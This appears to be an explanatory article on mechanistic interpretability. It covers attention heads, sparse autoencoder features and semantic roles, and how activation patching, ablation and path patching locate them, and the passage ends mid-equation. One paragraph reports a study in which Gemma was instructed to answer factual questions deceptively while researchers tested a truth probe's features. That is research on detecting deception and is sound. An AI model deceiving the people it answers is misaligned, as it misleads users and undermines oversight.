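# Attention heads, sparse autoencoder features and semantic roles in transformers

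## Heads, features and roles: the background

Attention heads and sparse autoencoder features are two of the units into which researchers divide a transformer language model to study how it works. The model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. An attention head is a small component built into that network. Researchers extract sparse autoencoder features later, by training a second network on the first one's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Researchers use both in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a network's activations.

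In linguistics, a semantic role, or thematic role, is the part a participant plays in an event. The agent performs the action, and the patient undergoes it. A language model presumably has to track roles, since a story in which the tiger punched the panther goes on differently from one in which the panther punched the tiger. It is much less obvious where in the network this happens and in what form.

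### Agent and patient

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two animals and one verb.

| Sentence | Subject | Agent | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger punched the panther. | tiger | tiger | panther |
| The panther was punched by the tiger. | panther | tiger | panther |
| The panther punched the tiger. | panther | panther | tiger |
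| The tiger was punched by the panther. | tiger | panther | tiger |

In the active sentences the subject is the agent. In the passive ones the two come apart: the tiger of the last sentence is the grammatical subject, and it is the tiger that takes the blow. (The noun after "by" is the object of a preposition. Denning and colleagues loosely call it the grammatical object.)

A sentence about one animal punching another is reversible, because either animal could plausibly have punched the other and only the grammar shows which one did. "The ball was kicked by the boy" is easier, because a reader who ignored the grammar would still get it right. Denning and colleagues suspect that natural text contains few hard cases, so a model can do well on it by relying on plausibility.

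Across the four sentences, the tiger is the subject twice and the agent twice, but it is both at once only in the first. Knowing only the subject, or only whether the sentence is active or passive, therefore doesn't help in guessing the agent, but the two together determine it. Let $s$ be $+1$ if the tiger is the subject and $-1$ if the panther is, and let $v$ be $+1$ for active and $-1$ for passive. The tiger is the agent exactly when $s \times v = +1$, and no weighted sum of $s$ and $v$ gives the same answer as their product in all four cases. Swapping the agent also always means changing either the subject or the voice, so the set contains no minimal pair for roles (two inputs that differ only in the property under study), and a careful experiment needs all four sentences.

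Linguists disagree about what a semantic role is. In "The Case for Case" (1968), Charles Fillmore proposed a short universal list of case roles, including agent and instrument, which belong to the underlying structure of a sentence and stay the same when the surface grammar changes. In "John opened the door", "The key opened the door" and "The door opened", the subject is in turn the agent, the instrument and the thing affected.

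PropBank, a lexical resource that linguists use to annotate text, has no universal list of roles. Each sense of each verb has its own set of numbered roles, as described in *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis* (Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin, 2025). For "eat", ARG0 is the eater and ARG1 is the meal. The computer is ARG1 in both "I broke the computer" and "The computer broke", although it is the object of the first sentence and the subject of the second. ARG0 is usually an agent and ARG1 a patient, but each verb's entry defines what its numbers mean.

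David Dowty (1991) replaced discrete roles with two clusters of properties, which a participant can have more or fewer of. A proto-agent has properties such as volition, sentience, causing the event and moving. A proto-patient tends to change state or be affected by what happens. A punching tiger has all the proto-agent properties. A storm that flattens a house causes the event and moves, but it lacks volition and sentience. Someone who hears a noise is sentient but causes nothing.

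Spaulding and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label verb participants in a large corpus with both PropBank numbers and properties of Dowty's kind. The model assigned ARG0 to 90.5% of the participants it marked as having instigated the event, 77.5% of those acting by volition, 62.7% of the sentient ones and only 29.6% of those that changed location. Because the model produced both sets of labels, these figures are evidence of its consistency more than of its accuracy. They do show how loosely the properties are correlated. Anyone who claims to have found "agent" inside a network may have found volition or causation instead, and the tiger and panther sentences cannot separate the two, because the animal that punches has both.

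### The residual stream and the attention head

A transformer begins by turning each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, its embedding. The network then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of these computes a vector at every token, which the network adds to the vector already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

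$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_i^{\ell} + \text{MLP}_i^{\ell}.$$

Unrolled over all the layers, this says that the residual stream is the embedding plus everything that any sublayer has added so far. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them adds something that cancels it. (The equation omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each sublayer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that for a fixed input it mostly reweights the contributions.)

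The MLP works on each token separately. Only the attention sublayer moves information between tokens, through several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use often, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and $d = 768$.

Each head $h$ has its own weight matrices. At every token it computes a query $q_i = W_Q^h x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K^h x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V^h x_i$, all of them short vectors of length $d_{\text{head}}$ (64 in GPT-2 Small). The query at token $i$, multiplied with the key at token $j$, gives a score for how much token $j$ matters to token $i$. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

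$$A_{ij}^h = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}.$$

The head output is the weighted average of the values:

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h \, v_j.$$

Suppose that at the token "punched" a head puts nearly all its attention weight on "tiger". Its output there is nearly the value vector of "tiger", which brings information about the tiger to the verb. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of token is separate from the choice of information. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which token the information comes from, while $W_V$ and the output matrix determine what the head takes from that token and how it enters the residual stream.

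The usual description of the last step makes the heads look entangled. The layer stacks its $H$ head outputs into one long vector and multiplies the stack by a single output matrix $W_O$. But $W_O$ can be cut into slices, one for each head, and the multiplication then falls apart into a sum:

$$\text{Attn}_i = W_O \begin{bmatrix} z_i^1 \\ \vdots \\ z_i^H \end{bmatrix} = \left[\, W_O^1 \;\cdots\; W_O^H \,\right] \begin{bmatrix} z_i^1 \\ \vdots \\ z_i^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h \, z_i^h.$$

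In GPT-2 Small, the stack consists of twelve 64-number vectors, 768 numbers in all, and each slice of $W_O$ is a 768-by-64 matrix that multiplies only one head's output. This separation by head is exact, so researchers can identify a single head's contribution and delete it, or replace it with its value from another input (activation patching), without changing the other eleven terms in the layer.

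Later layers respond nonlinearly to the sum of the heads' outputs, so deleting two heads can have an effect quite different from their separate effects added together. A head that can be removed cleanly may still have more than one function.

### Where the first noun's role can be

Both sums above run only over $j \le i$ because in a left-to-right model, like GPT-2 and most current language models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) expresses this rule as a mask that makes the matrix $A$ lower triangular.

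Under this rule, the activations at a noun can't reflect later words that determine its semantic role. In "The tiger punched" and "The tiger was punched", the model has received the same tokens up to and including "tiger", so the embeddings up to that point are identical. The first layer therefore produces identical results at "tiger", and so does every later layer. No head output, residual stream vector or feature at that token can differ between the two sentences. Any information about the tiger's role in these activations can only be a guess from the tokens so far, perhaps based on a tendency for nouns that open a sentence to be agents.

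The role of the first noun can therefore appear only at later tokens. The sentences diverge at the third word, "punched" in one and "was" in the other, but that word may not settle the role. "The tiger punched" could continue "by the panther ran off", and "The tiger was" could become "The tiger was punching". By the time the model reaches the second noun in any of the four full sentences, it has received everything it needs to assign both roles.

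This is a strong hint about where roles are located. At least one head has to carry information about the tiger forward to the verb or beyond, since MLPs cannot move information between tokens. The component that works out the role need not be a head, though, because an MLP at the verb could do it with the information that heads have brought there. The rule also affects how experiments must be designed. Denning and colleagues took their sentence representations from the full stop in the left-to-right models they studied. The rule does not apply to BERT, an older Google model that processes a sentence in both directions at once, so its activations at "tiger" can reflect the whole sentence.

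### Sparse autoencoders

An attention head is a component of the network, while a feature, in the sense of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), is a direction in activation space. Researchers turned to directions because single neurons had proved hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation for such polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction and letting the directions overlap.

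An SAE tries to recover those directions. It takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries, from the residual stream for instance, and encodes it as a longer vector $f$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is usually several times $d$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

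Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one learned direction, and the matching entry of $f$ is its activation on that token. The reconstruction is thus a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

over a very large number of activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the entries of $f$ and so pushes most of them to zero, with $\lambda$ setting how hard. Without it, an SAE with more directions than dimensions could copy its input perfectly and separate nothing. Counting the nonzero entries would be a more direct penalty, but the count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Barez and colleagues add a practical detail: researchers usually fix the length of the decoder's columns at one, since otherwise the SAE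 could shrink all its activations and lengthen the columns to compensate, which lowers the penalty without making anything sparser.

The reconstruction is never exact. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a normalised reconstruction error of 0.21 for an SAE with 16,384 features on one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. An analysis of the features misses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

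SAEs are trained without labels for roles such as agent and patient. Training produces thousands of unlabelled directions, and researchers then label each feature, typically by looking for what the passages that activate it most have in common. These labels are hypotheses. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Training an SAE does not establish that a direction meets either condition. They also describe attention outputs as less studied than the other usual places to train an SAE, the residual stream and MLP outputs. This is unfortunate for the study of roles, because much of the computation involved has to go through attention.

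### Reading information and using it

The older way to look for a property inside a network is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts the property. If a probe can predict from the activations at the end of the sentence whether the tiger was the agent, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, explains that the probe is trained after the model, so its accuracy reflects a correlation that may play no part in the model's predictions.

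A probe may also succeed for the wrong reasons. It can detect something that only correlates with the property, as being the subject correlates with being the agent in active sentences, or it can be flexible enough to fit noise. One check for excess flexibility is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. This check doesn't show whether the model uses the property.

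To show use, a researcher has to intervene. Amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, takes the direction $w$ along which a linear probe reads the property and removes it from the activation:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

The model then continues from $\tilde{x}$. If it does worse on a relevant task, this is evidence that it was using the removed information, provided the removal did not also damage something else. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

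Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the features a probe relies on also affect the model's answer. They instructed Gemma to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively and used an existing linear probe for truth. They then ranked the SAE features by how closely each aligns with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to it. Only 2 of the top 16 features were on both lists. Deleting features that ranked high on both flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they deleted, compared with about 6% for features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. This comparison somewhat favors the shared features, which were chosen partly because the answer was sensitive to them. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the contrast shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%.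 Even so, most of what the probe relied on had little to do with the answer.

Activations can also affect a model's answer even when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in vision transformers trained to count objects. These models process image patches instead of words. In the middle layers, swapping the activations of the patches that showed the objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from those patches, but swapping their activations no longer affected the answer. Researchers who search for semantic roles with probes alone could therefore choose the wrong layer, as well as mistake a by-product for a mechanism.

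There are three candidates for the right unit in such a search. The first is the attention head, because the architecture keeps heads separate and an intervention can reveal what each one does. The second is the sparse feature, because a single head may do several unrelated things at once, while a good feature represents only one thing. The third is the binding of a word to a role, because a model that represents "tiger", "panther" and "agent" must also represent which animal is the agent. A tensor product representation does this by multiplying a vector for the word with a vector for its role.

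## How an intervention on one attention head works

A layer's attention output is the exact sum of its heads' outputs, so activation patching can target a single head. However, the best-known early use of this method in language models intervened on all the heads in a layer together.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer relative of GPT-2 Small, retrieves facts. After "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should predict "Seattle". Their procedure, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt.

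1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, so the model will probably lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays in place, but the researchers put back one saved activation at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point from the mixture.

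Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}[o]$ its probability once the clean value of activation $h$ is back. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of $h$ are

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{IE}(h) = P_{*,h}[o] - P_*[o].$$

Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject in layer 15 raised the probability in the corrupted run by an average of 8.7 percentage points.

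Meng and colleagues then tried to separate attention from MLPs by restoring the output of one sublayer at a time. This had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers together. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring ten attention outputs raised the probability of the correct answer to 16.5%. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads in each layer, so those outputs came from 250 heads. The result shows that attention matters at that token, but not which heads are responsible.

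Windows also make the results harder to interpret. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda restored MLP layers in GPT-2 XL both jointly and one by one. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect of joint restoration was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the separate effects, so a window's effect can't be divided among its layers.

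Researchers later used the term "causal tracing" for almost any localisation by activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise against the term in *How to use and interpret activation patching* because this broad use causes confusion.

### Patching a single head

The head-level version usually needs no noise. It uses two ordinary prompts with different correct answers, for example:

- Clean: "The panther was punched by the tiger. The animal that threw the punch was the"
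- Corrupted: "The tiger was punched by the panther. The animal that threw the punch was the"

The correct next word is "tiger" for the clean prompt and "panther" for the corrupted one. The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the score that the model gives a possible next token before a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and here

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{tiger}) - \text{logit}(\text{panther}).$$

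If the model solves the task, LD is positive for the clean prompt and negative for the corrupted one. The experiment has five steps.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the head output $z_i^h$ for every head $h$ and token $i$.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, save the same vectors and record LD.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, and overwrite the output of one chosen head with its clean value before the output matrix $W_O$ multiplies it.
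4. Let the model compute everything downstream from the changed residual stream.
5. Read off the new LD and compare it with the one from step 2.

The overwriting changes the layer's attention output at token $i$ by exactly

$$\Delta \text{Attn}_i = W_O^h \left( z_{i,\text{clean}}^h - z_{i,\text{corr}}^h \right).$$

The layer's other heads keep their outputs, but later heads and MLPs receive a different input and may respond to it, and the final LD includes whatever they do. To compare results across prompts, researchers normalise the change:

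$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corr}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corr}}}.$$

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. A negative effect means the head's clean output pushed the model further towards the wrong animal.

The replacement happens before the output matrix because the usual implementation adds the heads together in that multiplication. A second reason is that most recent models use grouped-query attention, where several heads share one set of keys and values, so changing a shared key or value would affect the whole group. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study of how models infer abstract rules from examples in the prompt, avoids this by patching $z$, which each head still computes separately.

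### Two heads that cancel

Suppose that the model gives an LD of +3.0 on the clean prompt and −3.0 on the corrupted one, and that two heads in one layer carry information about the animals. Suppose also that the layer's other heads contribute nothing and that the effects of the two heads add together. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Restored from the clean run | LD | Change in LD | Normalised effect |
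|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head A | −1.0 | +2.0 | 0.33 |
| Head B | −4.8 | −1.8 | −0.30 |
| The layer's whole attention output | −2.8 | +0.2 | 0.03 |

A researcher who patched only whole layers would see a change of 0.2 and probably move on to the next layer. Patching each head separately reveals two of the strongest effects in the experiment. Adding more prompts to the layer-level measurement would only give a more precise estimate of the same small sum.

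Real models contain such pairs. One well-studied task for GPT-2 Small uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Researchers write head 7 in layer 10 as 10.7, counting both layers and heads from zero. Head 10.0 raises the score of the correct name, and head 10.7 lowers it.

Results for a whole layer can also be misleading when no effects cancel out. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much each head contributed to the right answer when a model had to retrieve something from a long text. Within a layer, a few heads contributed substantially while many others were nearly inactive.

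### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation starts from the clean run and removes a head's contribution by replacing its output with another vector, since the layer has to receive some vector from the head. There are three common choices for the replacement.

Zero ablation sets $z^h$ to zero. This approximates a network without the head, but later layers were trained with the head's typical output present. Removing it can push their inputs outside the normal range and reduce the model's performance even if the head does nothing specific to the task.

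Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a dataset. This keeps the constant part of the head's contribution and removes everything that depends on the particular input. A related method inserts an average into the corrupted run instead. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports such a test, using clean prompts that list pairs of opposites and corrupted prompts that list unrelated pairs. It inserts a head's mean output over the clean prompts into a corrupted run and measures the rise in the probability of the right answer. Averaging removes the influence of individual words, so any effect should come from what the clean prompts have in common.

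Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt. This reverses the patching experiment above by putting a corrupted value into the clean run. It removes only what differs between the two prompts. If a head only makes animal names more likely, its output would be similar on tiger and panther prompts, so swapping it would change little. Zero ablation could make the same head look important because it would remove the head's entire output, including the preference for animal names.

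Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching between prompts for this reason and because it tends to keep activations closer to their normal range. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) consider mean ablation a reasonable alternative in practice. A newer option is optimal ablation, which *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes as a search for the substitute value that distorts the model least.

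### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input of every later component. Head A may therefore affect the answer directly or through a later head B. Path patching separates the two routes by letting the patch reach only one destination.

To test the route from A to B, a researcher first saves A's output on the corrupted prompt. The model then runs on the clean prompt, but B receives an altered input:

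$$\tilde{x}_B = x_B - W_O^A z_{\text{clean}}^A + W_O^A z_{\text{corr}}^A.$$

All other components still receive A's clean output. If the logit difference drops, the part of A's effect that goes through B must be responsible. (The formula shows the direct connection and leaves out layer normalisation.)

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two networks for which ordinary patching gives the same result. In one, component A affects the answer only through component B. In the other, A affects the answer directly, and B only amplifies or dampens the signal. Path patching distinguishes them because it finds a direct connection from A to the output only in the second network. In the study of semantic roles, path patching could distinguish a head that brings the word "tiger" to the end of the sentence from an earlier head that affects which noun the later head attends to.

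### Estimating thousands of patches at once

GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so patching each one takes 144 runs for every pair of prompts, and more if each token is tested separately. Its heads and MLPs have 32,491 connections, including those to the input and output. Testing every connection takes a lot of compute, and larger models have far more connections.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus. For a metric $M$, such as the logit difference, the estimated effect of replacing a head's clean output with its corrupted one is

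$$\hat{e}_h = \sum_i \left( z_{i,\text{corr}}^h - z_{i,\text{clean}}^h \right)^{\top} \left. \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i^h} \right|_{\text{clean}},$$

a formula that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives for components in general. The derivative measures how fast the metric changes for a tiny change in the head's output, and the formula assumes that the rate stays the same all the way to the corrupted value. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give the estimates for all heads.

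Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for connections. If $o_u$ is what component $u$ adds to the residual stream ($W_O^h z^h$ for a head), the estimate for the connection from $u$ to a later component $v$ is

$$\hat{e}_{u \to v} = \left( o_u^{\text{corr}} - o_u^{\text{clean}} \right)^{\top} \left. \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v} \right|_{\text{clean}},$$

where $x_v$ is the input of $v$. This approximates what path patching would show for that one connection.

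Both estimates fail where the metric is flat. In an invented example, a connection carries a single number $a$, the metric is $M = \min(a, 1)$, and $a$ is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting the connection lowers $M$ from 1 to 0, but the derivative at $a = 3$ is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

Hanna and colleagues addressed this with integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring the importance of inputs. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ steps and averages the derivative over the blends:

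$$\hat{e}^{\text{IG}}_{u \to v} = \left( o_u^{\text{corr}} - o_u^{\text{clean}} \right)^{\top} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left. \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v} \right|_{e_{\text{corr}} + \frac{k}{m}(e_{\text{clean}} - e_{\text{corr}})}.$$

They chose $m = 5$. If $a$ in the example rises evenly as the embeddings change, the five blends give it the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The derivative is 1 at the first value and 0 at the other four, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is $0.2 \times (0 - 3) = -0.6$. The true change is −1, and the estimate approaches it as the number of steps grows.

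In a real network, blending the embeddings also changes every other activation, so EAP-IG doesn't estimate a run in which only one connection is corrupted. A related method blends the component's own output instead, which Hanna and colleagues found slower and about as good.

Researchers use such scores to select a circuit, a subset of components and connections that is thought to carry out one task. To test a circuit's faithfulness, they corrupt everything outside it and check how much of the full model's behaviour remains. Hanna and colleagues did this for six tasks in GPT-2 Small. Circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP, and more faithful on many tasks. In some cases, circuits based on actual patching were more faithful than both. Searches for semantic-role circuits have also used EAP-IG, so its approximations can affect their results.

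*Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and EAP-IG need a corrupted prompt whose tokens line up with those of the clean one. This is easy when the corrupted prompt only swaps "tiger" and "panther". Comparing active with passive is harder, because "The tiger was punched by the panther" has two more words than "The tiger punched the panther", so the later tokens no longer correspond.

### The choice of corruption and metric

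Zhang and Nanda tested how much the results depend on how they corrupted the prompt. One of their tasks gives GPT-2 Small a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 45. They corrupted the "45" by either replacing it with "01" or adding Gaussian noise to its embedding, and then patched each head.

When the metric was logit difference, token replacement identified five heads and noise identified eight. Only three heads were on both lists. Four of the five heads from token replacement also appear in circuits that other researchers had found with more elaborate methods. Zhang and Nanda judged the results from noise to be extremely noisy.

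A likely reason is that a model never receives noisy embeddings in training, so its internal mechanisms may break down. On the task with Mary and John, the heads that copy the right name normally gave it 0.58 of their attention, but under noise they gave it 0.26 and the wrong name 0.21. Restoring a group of earlier heads that influence this choice brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04 after token replacement, but only to 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend token replacement wherever suitable prompts exist.

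The results also weaken the evidence from causal tracing that factual recall is sharply localized. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high under noise as under token replacement. But for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

Even with token replacement, the choice of token matters. Zhang and Nanda missed at least two of the three main name-copying heads when they changed the second "John", but found all three using the logit difference when they replaced the first two names with unrelated ones. A patch can only trace information that differs between the prompts. In the tiger and panther pair, the agent and the subject both differ, so a head with a large effect could be tracking either.

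The choice of metric can hide heads as well. A probability can't fall below zero, so if the corrupted model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.03, a head that makes the answer less likely can lower that probability only slightly. Zhang and Nanda missed head 11.10, which lowers the score of the right name, when they used probability, but found it when they used the logit difference. Probabilities also distort effect sizes, since adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

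But the logit difference can give false positives. The corrupted model usually gives the wrong animal a higher logit, and a patch that merely damages the model can shrink this gap and so raise LD. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest looking at the two logits separately. They also recommend using narrow differences between prompts to find candidate heads, and a wide range of prompts to confirm that a circuit is complete.

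### Restoring a head and removing it

Patching a clean head output into the corrupted run tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching a corrupted output into the clean run tests whether the clean output is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a model that is right only if a particular component is active. Two heads, A and B, feed that component, and the corruption switches off both.

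| The component needs | Gain from restoring A | Loss from removing A | Loss minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| both A and B | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| either A or B | 1 | 0 | −1 |

When the component needs both heads A and B, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. When either head is enough, removing A alone has no effect because B is still there. An experiment that only restores or only removes single heads would miss both heads in one of these cases.

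Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study the difference in the last column under the name of interaction. If $Y$ is the metric, it equals

$$\text{INT} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{removed}} - Y_{\text{restored}} + Y_{\text{corr}}.$$

The head's effect provably depends little on the rest of the model when the two prompts produce similar activations, or when the later layers respond almost linearly.

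They then ranked the heads of several models by the effect of restoring them and of removing them. In GPT-2 Small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the task with Mary and John, the correlation was 0.919 when the corruption swapped the names and 0.509 when it replaced them all. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with all the names replaced fell to 0.15. Swapping tiger and panther resembles the milder corruption, so restoring and removing may agree fairly well there, but the only way to check is to run both.

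Removing and restoring heads can also point to different locations for the same computation. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports patching experiments on a transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers and has three heads in each of its 18 layers. On one task, among the third heads of each layer, removal had the largest effect in layer 0 and restoration had the largest effect in layer 6. Restoration tends to show larger effects for later components, because a clean activation late in the network already reflects the clean computations before it.

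### Self-repair

When a researcher removes a head, later components may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer often caused another to make up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off components at random and might encourage redundancy.

Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that work at about 70%. At that rate, a head that adds 2.0 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.6, because later components would supply the other 1.4 when the head was removed. Removing the head would still have a measurable effect, but the head could rank below less important heads that nothing compensates for.

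*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports how common this is for single heads in Pythia-1B, an open model, on a million tokens of its training data. For each head, the researchers took the 2% of tokens on which the head had the largest direct effect on the model's output, and replaced the head's output there with its output from another input. For many heads in the later layers, other parts of the model partly compensated for the change.

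When an attention head is removed, later heads that normally counteract it can compensate by doing so less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines the removal of the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which normally lower the score of a name that earlier heads have raised, account for 39% of the compensation because they have less to lower once the earlier heads are gone. Other heads start copying the name themselves, by a different mechanism.

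One remedy is to measure a head's direct effect, its own contribution to the logit difference before later components respond. Another is to record every later head's contribution before and after the removal, as *Copy Suppression* does, to find the heads that compensate. Researchers can also remove several heads together, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly, and the effects of group removals don't simply add up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit for this task did.

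### What recent work recommends

In publications from 2026, researchers call for several kinds of evidence about the same component. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the case for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it and the effect carries over to new examples. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add that a large interaction is informative in itself. However, a head's apparent importance may depend on the prompts, and ranking heads one at a time may miss heads that matter only in combination.

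*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses two control experiments that would also work for studying roles. In one, the researchers patch the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the proposed circuit. In the other, they patch the circuit's own heads with outputs from a prompt that has the same structure but different words. In the tiger and panther example, the second control could use the prompt "The wolf was punched by the fox". The head outputs from this prompt contain nothing that favours the tiger, so if LD still rises, the patch has probably just removed information about the panther.

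Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful patching experiment supports only a claim about the average effect of a particular change on a particular metric over the prompts tested. It does not show that the component is the only mechanism for the behaviour, or that the effect would hold for other prompts. If patching a head had a strong effect on the tiger and panther pair, a researcher could say that the head's output affects which animal the model names, but not yet that the head tracks agents.

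## The case that individual heads have distinct functions

If the head is the right unit of analysis, intervening on heads one at a time should reveal easily described functions that together explain how the model reaches its answer. The best-known attempt to show this is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which traced a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 Small.

### The indirect object circuit

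Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model scored the right name above the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses the task and reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the paper's own prompts.

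A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. To see how the model solves it, Wang and colleagues used path patching, working backwards from the output. Their corrupted prompts kept the template, and so the grammar, but used three unrelated names so that none was repeated.

The researchers began with heads that directly affect the output at the last token. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three attend mainly to "Mary". To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For these three heads, that name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of the name they attend to.

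The next question was why the name-copying heads attend to Mary and not to John. Path patching into their queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. These attend from the last token to the second "John", and their output steers the later heads away from the first "John". Wang and colleagues found that this output carries two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. They patched in outputs from prompts that altered one signal or both, and the resulting logit difference was approximately

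$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}},$$

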